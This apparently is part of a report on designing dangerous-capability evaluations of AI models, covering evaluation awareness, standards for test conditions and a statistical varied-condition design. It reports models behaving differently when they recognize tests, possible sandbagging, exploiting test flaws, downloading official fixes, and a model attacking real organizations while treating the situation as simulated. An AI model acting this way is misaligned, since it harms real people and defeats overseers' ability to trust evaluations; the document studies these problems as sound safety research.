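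Repeating the test did not expose the evaluators' mistake, even though Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. Rewording the task or changing the temperature would probably not have helped either, since every variant would have run in the same misconfigured environment.

Anthropic later recreated the situation in a full simulation in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, correctly this time, so it is hard to predict how the newer models would behave on the real internet. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts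 to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognized the evaluation.

AISI's disagreement with Anthropic began with a separate incident in AISI's own cyber tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested the model in simulated versions of the incident. The model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

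Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The misconfigured tests support this advice. A model that considers anything acceptable in a simulation will cause harm whenever it wrongly thinks it is in one. Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation when uncertain because so many of their training environments are simulated.

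### A cue that every variant shares

Deliberate variation can help evaluators detect evaluation awareness if the model recognizes the test by details that differ between variants. Suppose a model recognizes a test by a made-up company name. An evaluator who tries several names, some of them realistic, will see the model's behavior change and can investigate why. If the model instead recognizes the test because every task is unusually tidy and has a single checkable answer, changing the names will have no effect.

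The model of a score from the start of the report can express the difference. Let $\delta$ be the effect of recognizing a test, and suppose that the model always recognizes tests and never mistakes real use for one. The average over all test conditions then estimates

$$\mu + \delta$$

instead of the value $\mu$ that applies in real use. Testing more conditions reduces the error from between-condition variance, $\sigma^2_c/C$, but leaves $\delta$ unchanged. The confidence interval becomes narrower around the wrong value.

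Variants are much more useful if the model recognizes them as tests at widely different rates. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 25 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 5 percent when it does. If it recognizes three variants in 25, 50 and 75 percent of runs, the rates of harmful behavior will be 20, 15 and 10 percent. A line through these points reaches 25 percent at zero recognition. If it recognizes the variants in 94, 96 and 98 percent of runs, the rates will be 6.2, 5.8 and 5.4 percent. With 200 runs per variant, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the evaluator would see no trend and might conclude the result was robust.

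The calculation assumes that the variants differ only in how easily the model recognizes them as tests, and that the evaluator can measure recognition accurately. But a less recognizable variant may also be harder or offer different opportunities for harm. Extrapolating to zero recognition is therefore risky even when the rates fall on a straight line.

Removing suspected cues one at a time can mislead, just as changing one setting at a time can. If an artificial company name and an unusually tidy file system are each enough for a model to recognize a test, the model will still recognize it when only one of them is removed.

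### Which safety claims survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap directly. Their Evaluation Differential is

$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is the average score for some behavior under test-like conditions and $P_D$ is the average under conditions that resemble real use. It doesn't matter for this definition whether the model consciously recognizes a test, only whether its behavior differs.

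An overall average cannot reveal the differential, which is the rate of a behavior in tests minus its rate in real use. One model might always show a behavior in tests and never in real use, while another shows it half the time in both. In an equal mixture of the two settings, both average 50 percent, but their differentials are 1 and 0. This limitation applies only to averages that discard the setting. An evaluator who records the setting of each run can calculate the differential, provided that some runs really resemble ordinary use. A benchmark conducted entirely under test conditions contains no such runs, however many prompts it includes.

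How much damage a differential does depends on the claim that an evaluator wants to make.

| Claim | What remains if behavior differs between tests and use |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | Still true under the tested conditions |
| Real use will be no worse than the test | Holds if the test is known to bring out at least as much of the behavior |
| The model does this in a certain share of cases | Weaker, because the share in real use may differ |
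| The rate in real use is below a safety limit | May be false even though the test result was below the limit |

For example, suppose a model schemes in 5 percent of test cases and the limit for real use is 10 percent. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 points higher in real use, the differential is −20 points and the real rate is 25 percent. The test result seemed comfortably below the limit, but a differential just beyond −5 points would have been enough to exceed it. When nobody can estimate the differential, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the claim as weakened until someone can.

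When a model may recognize a dangerous capability test, success is much more reliable evidence than failure. A model that completes a simulated attack has the necessary skills, assuming it didn't find the answer or exploit the scoring. A failure supports a safety claim only if the test drew out at least as much ability as a misuser could, and a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, would not meet that condition.

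Evidence that a model recognized a test doesn't by itself overturn a claim about its behavior in real use. In the test of destructive coding, internal signs of recognition appeared in about 16 percent of cases, but Vishwarupe and colleagues had no matching measurements of behavior under realistic conditions, so they suspend the claim about real use without declaring it false. Their framework has so far been used only for retrospective analyses of published reports, which don't show whether evaluators can estimate a differential precisely enough to make a decision.

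### Making tests resemble real use

If a shared cue causes the problem, evaluators can try to remove it. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest rerunning a task under conditions that match real use and asking independent raters whether they can tell the two versions apart. A model may still notice differences that people miss. People may also disagree about which conditions are realistic, and if developers alone decide, they could choose ones that support the claims they already wanted to make.

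AISI tested whether models acting as research assistants would sabotage safety research. To make the tests more realistic, it built a scaffold that simulates the settings in which people use these models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes the methods. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, models did little better than chance when asked to distinguish the scaffold's transcripts from those of AISI's real use of Claude Code. The scaffold's transcripts also seemed less like tests in 74 percent of direct comparisons with transcripts from Petri, the open-source auditing tool on which AISI had built the scaffold.

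This is good evidence that evaluators can remove the cues in a model's surroundings. The remaining awareness came from the task itself, which is harder to disguise. A request to do safety research that includes an easy opportunity for sabotage may look like a test in any setting. AISI also acknowledges that it has tried only a limited number of scenarios.

The same problem is harder to solve in cyber capability tests. Few ordinary users ask a model to attack an entire network, and evaluators can't collect a representative sample of real attacks as easily as they can collect ordinary coding sessions. Greater realism may even lower the score, because a model may refuse to attack a target that looks real.

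Evaluators can also leave the test unchanged and suppress the model's awareness of it by altering the model's internal activity, as testers did with Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do this, because they otherwise have no good way to deal with awareness that a model doesn't voice. If a capability score rises sharply when evaluators suppress awareness, the model was probably holding back. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the model was doing its best, because the intervention may have failed to remove the awareness or may have also damaged the model's abilities.

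## What evaluation standards ask for: fixed, varied or reported conditions

Several documents now advise evaluators on how to choose test conditions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most legal weight. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can show they comply with the AI Act by following the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list of signatories. The rules for dangerous capability evaluations are in that chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

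The US standards agency NIST is preparing guidance, AI 800-2, on benchmarks scored by a program or an AI model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the first public draft, from January 2026, which was open for comment until the end of March. NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, still relied on that draft in its July guidance. The Frontier Model Forum describes what its member companies do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside evaluators. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists 28 criteria for what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks.

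| Document | Hold conditions constant? | Vary them? | Search for the strongest? | Disclose them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, safety chapter | Yes, so that others can reproduce the result | Optional, as one way to show rigor | Yes | To the EU's AI Office on request; the public may get only a summary |
| NIST, draft AI 800-2 | Yes, for comparisons | Through sensitivity analyses | If the purpose calls for it | Yes |
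| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, when comparing models | Yes, by rewording prompts | Yes, when testing for a specific dangerous skill | In assessment reports |
| OpenAI | Yes, when comparing models | Optional, with a set of scaffolds chosen in advance | Yes, for claims about capabilities or safeguards | Yes |
| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | No rule | No rule | No rule | Yes, in detail |

### Matching the conditions to the claim

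OpenAI asks evaluators to start with the claim they want to make. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget a capable user would have. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared scaffold or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack the assumed adversary could carry out.

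The choice matters because a shared scaffold can lack a feature that a model needs, which makes the model look weaker than it is. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffold condensed earlier parts of a long conversation and kept what the task required. OpenAI wants evaluators to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested.

The Frontier Model Forum makes nearly the same distinction. It recommends that a company prompt both models in the same way when comparing a new model with an older one, but look for the model's best performance when testing for a skill that experts consider a barrier to causing severe harm. The EU code is stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities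 of likely misusers. Examples of elicitation include changing the scaffold, tools, prompts or computing budget, and training the model further.

This search is compatible with the code's reproducibility requirement. An evaluator can vary the conditions first, then record the best set-up precisely enough for someone else to rerun it.

Deciding when to stop searching is harder. The Forum bases the amount of effort on what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. It also suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating the result as valid for a limited time, because users often find new ways to get more out of a model soon after its release. However, OpenAI warns that testing safeguards with an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look more likely or more severe than it is.

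### Variation as a check

The European Commission's chapter comes close to recommending deliberate variation. It requires internal validity, meaning that a result is accurate for the setting tested, and suggests several ways to show this, such as rerunning an evaluation under different conditions and in different environments, for instance with stronger or weaker prompts. But it also lists large samples and careful reading of transcripts, so a company could choose those instead.

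For external validity, the chapter suggests documenting how diverse the test environment is and how it differs from the real world. Animal researchers would recognize this concern. However, a company could follow the suggestion by documenting that its environment has little diversity, without adding any.

In the Frontier Model Forum's example of variation, an evaluator might ask both "How would you synthesize compound X?" and "What is the procedure to create X?" to check that a correct answer doesn't depend on one particular phrasing.

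NIST's draft acknowledges that prompts and environments can change results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two additive sources of variation, the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of test questions, but its analysis may not account for others, such as prompt format. Leaving those out would omit the between-condition variance, $\sigma^2_c$, from the error formula for a capability score.

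The Princeton researchers want NIST to add tests with several runs and conditions. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times, reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults. The agents often handled these faults well, such as when a service timed out, but failed when an instruction was phrased differently. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

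Their advice suits a business that needs an agent to work every time. But a dangerous capability that works only some of the time is still worrying, because an attacker whose exploit fails can reword the prompt and try again.

### What companies disclosed

STREAM covers only reporting, so a company can meet it with a badly designed evaluation as long as readers can see how the company ran it. Two of STREAM's criteria concern test conditions.

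The first covers how the company brought out the model's abilities. At a minimum, the report must describe the prompts, the method of generating answers, and any tools or scaffold. For full credit, it must give much more detail, including how the company designed the prompts, the limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature. If some details are too sensitive to publish, an independent organization can check and vouch for them.

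The second criterion covers results under other important conditions, such as with different tools or weaker safeguards. A company that tried none can still get full credit by saying so and explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented model that scores 47.3 percent under standard conditions, 52.6 percent with extra scaffolding, and 63.7 percent when it also has a larger budget and can submit the best of five answers. These results show that the standard score was far below the maximum, but not how much of the last increase came from the larger budget and how much from the extra answers.

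*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used these criteria to compare three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Full detail on elicitation was one of seven criteria, out of 23 that applied, that no report met even in part. This means that no report gave the complete minimum description of elicitation for any of its tests. The reports may still have disclosed some details, because a report that describes its prompts and tools but not its method of generating answers also fails the criterion.

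The reports differed on other details. For a virology test, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human expert scores, while the o3 and Opus 4 reports gave expert scores but no intervals. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test met 11 of 23 criteria in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The comparison is limited because all three companies published their reports before STREAM existed. The three graders had also helped write the standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The graders chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

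In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for mentions of elicitation methods in the safety reports of eight companies. It found some for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI said it had used custom training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but did not specify which tests they applied to.

The EU code lets the AI Office request a detailed description of a company's evaluations, but the public version needs only a high-level account of the results. A regulator may therefore be able to check whether the company tried more than one set-up when outside researchers can't. The lack of public detail doesn't prove that a company ignored the code.

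### Why evaluators want common settings

If two models take the same test with the same scaffold and budget, a difference in their scores is easier to attribute to the models. Common settings also let evaluators track progress over time. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as an example. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up. Without the retests, a jump in the trend might have come from the software.

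A common setting also makes it harder for evaluators to pick a flattering result. A company that wants to release a model without costly safeguards benefits from a low score on a dangerous capability test. It could try several prompts and report only the lowest score, which would be too low because it was selected, just as the best of several is too high. Fixing the prompt in advance prevents this.

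Evaluators also have to agree on scoring. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 initially implied that the model could handle tasks of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and when those no longer counted as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two evaluators with identical scaffolds could therefore publish very different numbers if only one read the transcripts.

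The choice of a common setting can still favor one company. OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a possible shared scaffold. Codex helped GPT-5.5 in ExploitBench but not GPT-5 in METR's tests, so any advantage it gives OpenAI's models is inconsistent. Using several scaffolds from different developers would reduce the risk of favoring one company, and OpenAI's rule for comparisons allows this.

### What a common setting can hide

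Testing models under identical conditions can still hide differences between them. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later used a harder version in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

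This is especially risky when a company uses a comparison to clear a model for release. Suppose that with a small token budget, an older model already judged safe solves 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks and its successor solves 18 percent. With a large budget, the older model solves 25 percent and the successor solves 45 percent. A company that tested only with the small budget would see a slightly weaker successor and might release it without further tests. AISI found that newer models do gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

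Fixed settings also let developers optimize for the test. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tested several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. For a dangerous capability, developers may instead want a low score, but in both cases the score becomes a poorer guide to what the model does under settings that nobody prepared for.

### A fixed core and a varied set

An evaluator can run a core test under the same conditions for every model, then test the new model under other conditions as well. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to prompt models consistently but also repeat tests with varied prompts comes close to this. The evaluator can use the core score to compare models and the varied tests to check whether the new model can do more than it did on the core test, but shouldn't average the two.

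ExploitBench, for example, has 41 flaws and costs about $204 per run for Claude Mythos Preview. A rough cost estimate could assume that the core consists of three runs per flaw and that every condition costs the same.

| Design | Core runs | Varied runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 123 | 0 | $25,100 |
| Core plus 14 of the flaws, once under each of three other conditions | 123 | 42 | $33,700 |
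| Core plus all 41 flaws, once under each of three other conditions | 123 | 123 | $50,200 |
| Smaller core (two runs per flaw) plus all 41 flaws, once under one other condition | 82 | 41 | $25,100 |

The last design uses no more runs than the core alone, but it makes the core less precise, increasing the part of the standard error due to chance by about 22 percent. If earlier results count a flaw as solved when any of three runs succeeded, the new scores also aren't comparable with them, because two runs give a model fewer chances. The evaluator would have to recalculate the older scores from two runs per flaw. The second design avoids both problems but needs a third more runs, and these cover only 14 flaws, so they may miss an ability that shows up only on the other 27.

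The actual cost would probably be higher. A condition with a larger token budget costs more per run, and building a good scaffold can take an engineer weeks. If the new model does much better under one of the varied conditions, a company that wants to clear it by comparing it with the older model also has to run the older model under that condition.

The core will eventually become outdated, as AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens did. Replacing it requires retesting at least some older models, which takes 123 runs per model in this example. Otherwise, an evaluator can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better test.

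## A varied design for a cyber evaluation, with objections and replies

Nobody appears to have published a design for a dangerous capability evaluation that varies several conditions together, or a trial comparing such an evaluation with a standardized one. The government institutes' joint cyber tests came closest, but they changed one setting at a time. Researchers have worked out most of the steps such a design needs, but for other kinds of AI tests.

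Suppose an evaluator wants to apply those steps to 50 hacking tasks and can do at most 400 runs. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model succeeds in more than 50 percent of runs. All the success rates in this example are invented.

### Choosing what to vary

The evaluator first states whether the 50 percent threshold refers to the model's average success rate across the set-ups a competent attacker might reasonably use, or to its success rate with the best of those set-ups. The same runs can help estimate both, but the calculations differ.

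Next, the evaluator lists the features of the test that could have been different and decides how to treat each one.

| Feature | Settings | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Simple loop, or planner with a separate executor | Vary |
| Tools | Command line only, or command line and debugging tools | Vary |
| Instructions | Brief or detailed | Vary |
| Long conversations | Drop the earlier part or summarize it | Vary |
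| Token budget | Any level up to a high limit | Record when each run succeeds |
| Temperature | One value | Fix after trying several on practice tasks |
| Tasks, scoring, model version, hosting | One version | Fix |

The evaluation doesn't need separate runs for different token budgets, because one long run also gives the results at every lower limit if the model doesn't know its budget, as in *Beyond Success Rate*. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, likewise fixed the tasks, model version and hosting, and gave every scaffold the same context window and time limit.

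A small pilot then gives a first idea of which varied factors matter. When Messing used this method, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. If two settings of a factor differ by $g$ points and half the conditions use each, the factor adds $g^2/4$ to the variance between conditions. A 20-point gap between scaffolds therefore adds 100, and a 2-point gap between instructions adds 1.

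The pilot should include plain reruns, because results from two scaffolds may differ no more than results from two runs of the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models with three widely used scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. In some cases, though, the scaffold made a larger difference. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks with one model, and led one of them by 14 points on the hardest tasks with another. Because these gaps varied by model, the pilot has to use the model that the evaluator wants to test.

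Each rerun also has to run the model again. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8 percent of repeated requests to AI judges had at first returned a stored copy of the previous answer, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

An affordable pilot can detect only large effects. With 160 runs, half under each setting of every factor, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 8 points. The pilot would usually detect a 20-point difference but not a 5-point one. The evaluator can therefore use it to rank the factors, but not to show that a factor doesn't matter.

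The pilot also needs its own tasks. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark for tuning and the rest for the final result. With 50 tasks, that would leave only 10 to 15 for the final result, so this evaluator needs extra practice tasks.

### Eight combinations out of sixteen

Four factors with two settings each make 16 combinations. The evaluator can test half of them and still compare the settings of each factor fairly. To choose the half, the evaluator writes the two settings of each factor as −1 and +1, then keeps the eight combinations where the fourth factor equals the product of the other three. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses such a half to study four components of a coding agent.

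| Condition | Scaffold | Tools | Instructions | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loop | Basic | Brief | Drop |
| 2 | Planner | Basic | Brief | Summarize |
| 3 | Loop | Extended | Brief | Summarize |
| 4 | Planner | Extended | Brief | Drop |
| 5 | Loop | Basic | Detailed | Summarize |
| 6 | Planner | Basic | Detailed | Drop |
| 7 | Loop | Extended | Detailed | Drop |
| 8 | Planner | Extended | Detailed | Summarize |

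Each setting appears in four conditions, and each pair of settings from different factors appears in two. The comparison between scaffolds is fair because both are tested with the same mixture of tools, instructions and conversation handling. However, the design can't distinguish some interactions from each other. If the planner works especially well with the extended tools, the data will look the same as if detailed instructions worked especially well with summaries.

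When there are more possible combinations, an evaluation can test a smaller share of them. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divided a scaffold into five components with three settings each. They chose 18 of the 243 combinations, with every pair of settings appearing twice. The plan for *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, selects 242 of 30,720 combinations.

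In the hacking example, the evaluator runs each of the 50 tasks once under each of the eight conditions, which uses all 400 runs. Repeating each task eight times under one condition would add much less information about hacking tasks in general. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs of the same task on a code benchmark. By the formula for correlated measures in the mouse experiments, eight runs of one task would then provide only about as much information as 1.0 to 1.6 runs on separate tasks.

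An evaluator who can't run every task under every condition should rotate the conditions among the tasks instead of assigning them at random. The evidence for this comes from AI judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that rotating the judges reduced score variance on one benchmark by about 27 to 40 percent at the same cost.

Some other ways of saving runs suit dangerous capability evaluations less well. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) both allocate a limited number of judge calls according to how noisy each score is. A similar rule for hacking tasks would give few runs to a task that the model failed in its first attempts. It could therefore miss a task that the model solves once in 50 attempts, and the evaluator most needs to see results of this kind.

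After the runs, the evaluator fits a statistical model to the successes and failures. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, apply a suitable kind, the generalized linear mixed model, to AI benchmarks. For the hacking test, it could take the form

$$\log\frac{p_{ct}}{1-p_{ct}} = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_t$$

where $p_{ct}$ is the probability of success on task $t$ under condition $c$. The logarithm on the left keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The model estimates how widely the random condition effects $\alpha_c$ spread. With only one run of each task under each condition, the evaluator can't separate the interaction between task and condition from chance, so it is worth repeating a few tasks.

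### The average and its error

Suppose the model's success rate averages 40 percent over all reasonable conditions, and the true rates under different conditions have a standard deviation of 12 points. For simplicity, treat the runs as independent. A single run then has a variance of 40 × 60, or 2,400 squared points. If the evaluator puts all 400 runs into one condition chosen at random, the standard error of the score as an estimate of the overall average is

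$$\sqrt{12^2 + \frac{2400}{400}} \approx 12.2 \text{ points}$$

The usual 95 percent interval accounts only for chance, so it extends 4.8 points to either side. It contains the overall average only about 30 percent of the time, according to the coverage formula from the simulated animal studies.

With eight conditions of 50 runs each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12^2}{8} + \frac{2400}{400}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

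The evaluator should calculate the interval from the differences between the eight scores. With so few conditions, it runs from about 28 to 52 percent. This is more than twice as wide as the single condition's interval of about 10 points, but it will contain the overall average about 95 percent of the time.

The estimate of the spread is rough. The eight observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 14 points, because chance adds to the true spread of 12. Even after the evaluator subtracts the share due to chance, a 95 percent interval for the true spread runs from about 6 to 27 points.

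Twelve points is a large spread, and the varied design gains less when conditions matter less.

| True spread between conditions | Error with one condition | Coverage of its usual 95% interval | Error with eight conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 4.3 points | 74% | 2.7 points |
| 6 points | 6.5 points | 54% | 3.2 points |
| 12 points | 12.2 points | 30% | 4.9 points |

The first row corresponds to a real estimate by Messing, who found that the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some gaps between individual scaffolds are larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code.

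### Retesting the best condition

The average of 40 percent is below the developer's threshold, but some conditions are probably above it. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, the highest of eight will average about 57 percent, which is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean.

The evaluator doesn't know which condition that is. Each score comes from 50 runs and has a chance error of 6.9 points, so the observed scores spread more widely than the true rates. The highest observed score is expected to be

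$$40 + 1.42\sqrt{12^2 + \frac{2400}{50}} \approx 60 \text{ percent}$$

The condition that scored 60 percent owes part of its lead to luck. On average, the share of the lead that is real equals the true variance divided by the observed variance, $144/192$, or three quarters. The condition's expected true rate is therefore about 55 percent. This is also below 57 percent because the condition may not have the highest true rate of the eight.

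Dividing the 400 runs among more conditions makes this selection bias worse.

| Conditions | Runs in each | True rate of the best | Highest observed score | True rate of the condition with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| 8 | 50 | 57% | 60% | 55% |
| 16 | 25 | 61% | 67% | 56% |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the same bias in systems that repeatedly revise themselves and keep the version with the highest score. The systems overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average when they chose between versions using 16 test items, by 6.1 points with 64 items and by 1.8 points with 256.

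The bias is smaller when the candidates are similar or the test is long. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. When they chose the winning prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the rest, scores were 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on average than when they chose and scored it on the same questions.

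Their own method, SIREN, averages over the shortlisted prompts, giving more weight to those with higher scores. With the settings they used, a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 10 percent more weight, so the result is close to a plain average. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a stable estimate, but it would understate what a misuser could achieve with the best prompt.

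An evaluator could correct the 60 percent without further runs by multiplying the amount by which it exceeds the average by three quarters. This kind of correction, called shrinkage, removed most of the average bias in the self-improvement study. But in individual settings with 16 items, the corrected gains were still off by between −8.5 and +5.8 points, so fresh runs are safer for a decision about safeguards.

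Suppose the evaluator runs the leading condition another 100 times and clears the model only if the whole 95 percent interval lies below 50 percent, which requires at most 40 successes. If the true rate is 55 percent, the evaluator will wrongly clear the model less than 1 percent of the time. But if the true rate is 45 percent, the model will pass only about one time in five, so a developer who wants a fairer chance has to pay for more runs.

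An evaluator can't tell from fresh runs whether the condition won for a legitimate reason. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts. A condition that allowed this would probably win again on a retest, so the evaluator has to read transcripts of its successful runs.

### A safe average and a dangerous condition

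One objection to varied designs is that averaging across conditions can make a dangerous model look safe. The model in the example succeeds 40 percent of the time on average, but more than half the time in some conditions. NAAIMES suggests using the mean to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

The objection rules out using the average to clear a model, but varying the conditions also makes a dangerous condition easier to find. Under the example's assumptions, a randomly chosen condition has a 20 percent chance of having a true success rate above 50 percent. With eight such conditions, there is about an 84 percent chance that at least one has a rate that high.

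A skilled evaluator doesn't choose a condition at random, though. If the evaluator has already tuned one set-up carefully, the other seven may all be worse, and running them adds little to an estimate of the strongest performance. A balanced set also includes poor combinations on purpose. The eight conditions therefore work best as the first round of a search. If the results suggest that the planner, extended tools, detailed instructions and dropped conversations each help, the evaluator should retest with the combination of all four, which was not among the original eight.

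### Conditions without a population

The error of 4.9 points is calculated as if the eight conditions were a random sample from a larger set. Pollsters can draw voters from a register, but there is no register of the prompts and scaffolds that attackers might use. If the evaluator's list leaves out what attackers do, the interval describes a different set of conditions from the one attackers use.

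Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, avoid the problem by making no claim beyond the conditions they tested. They ran three small open models on five alignment benchmarks, with up to 48 combinations of prompt, temperature, number of examples and scoring method. On every benchmark, changing the combination could reverse which of two models looked better. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred.

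Anand shows how much such an assumption can matter. With unlimited questions and one AI judge, the generalizability coefficient for scores on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, was 0.60 when the possible judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.80 when they included only current models.

Given this objection, the interval can't be read as a statement about all attackers. It still supports a narrower claim about the 16 combinations in the plan, because a balanced half represents them well. Reporting only one condition has the same problem, since anyone who applies that result elsewhere is assuming that the other conditions would give the same answer. The most important finding in a dangerous capability evaluation, that the model can do something under at least one condition an attacker could reproduce, doesn't depend on a population.

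### Weak factors and convenient ones

Varying the wrong factors can give false assurance. Suppose the evaluator varies only the instructions, which have a spread of 2 points, and keeps one scaffold, although the choice of scaffold has a spread of 12 points. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{12^2 + \frac{2^2}{8} + \frac{2400}{400}}$$

which is still a little over 12 points. The eight scores will agree fairly well, so an interval based on them will extend only about 6 points to either side. It will contain the overall average less than 40 percent of the time, but readers may trust it more because the evaluator tested eight conditions. The mouse trials that varied breeders or experimenters had the same weakness.

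*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks using three scaffolds, two of which had little overall effect. But switching the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended answers changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. An evaluator who had varied only those two scaffolds would have concluded that the results were stable.

The pilot reduces this risk, but only for factors on the evaluator's list. A second team that builds its own set-up from the task descriptions would also vary things that nobody thought to list, much as a second laboratory does in animal research. But if every variant shares a cue that the model is being tested, a second team would not remove it. At a minimum, the evaluator should publish which features stayed fixed, so that readers don't mistake eight prompts for eight independent tests.

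Evaluators can also choose weak factors deliberately. A developer who wants a low and apparently robust score could test eight mediocre scaffolds, or eight wordings that make no difference. Li and colleagues limited their own freedom by fixing the settings and the measure of disagreement before they saw the results, and by requiring a documented source for every setting. They acknowledge that they still chose which comparisons to highlight after seeing the results. For a dangerous capability, the rules should also require that the conditions include the strongest publicly known scaffold. An outside body could choose some of the conditions after the developer has finished the model.

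An evaluator can manipulate a single condition in the same way unless they fix it in advance. Varied conditions are harder to manipulate only if someone else can check how the evaluator chose them.

### Cost and comparability

The varied and standardized designs both use 400 runs, but the varied one adds 160 for the pilot and 100 for the retest. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of six models on hacking tasks, capped spending at $3 per attempt. At that price, all 660 runs would cost at most $1,980. An average ExploitBench run with Claude Mythos Preview cost $204. At that price, the 660 runs would cost about $135,000, compared with $82,000 for the original 400.

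An evaluator with money for only 400 runs could use 80 for the pilot, 240 for the eight conditions and 80 for the retest. The error of the average rises from 4.9 to 5.3 points, which is still less than half the error of a single condition. But the pilot becomes very crude, with a standard error of 11 points for the gap between two settings.

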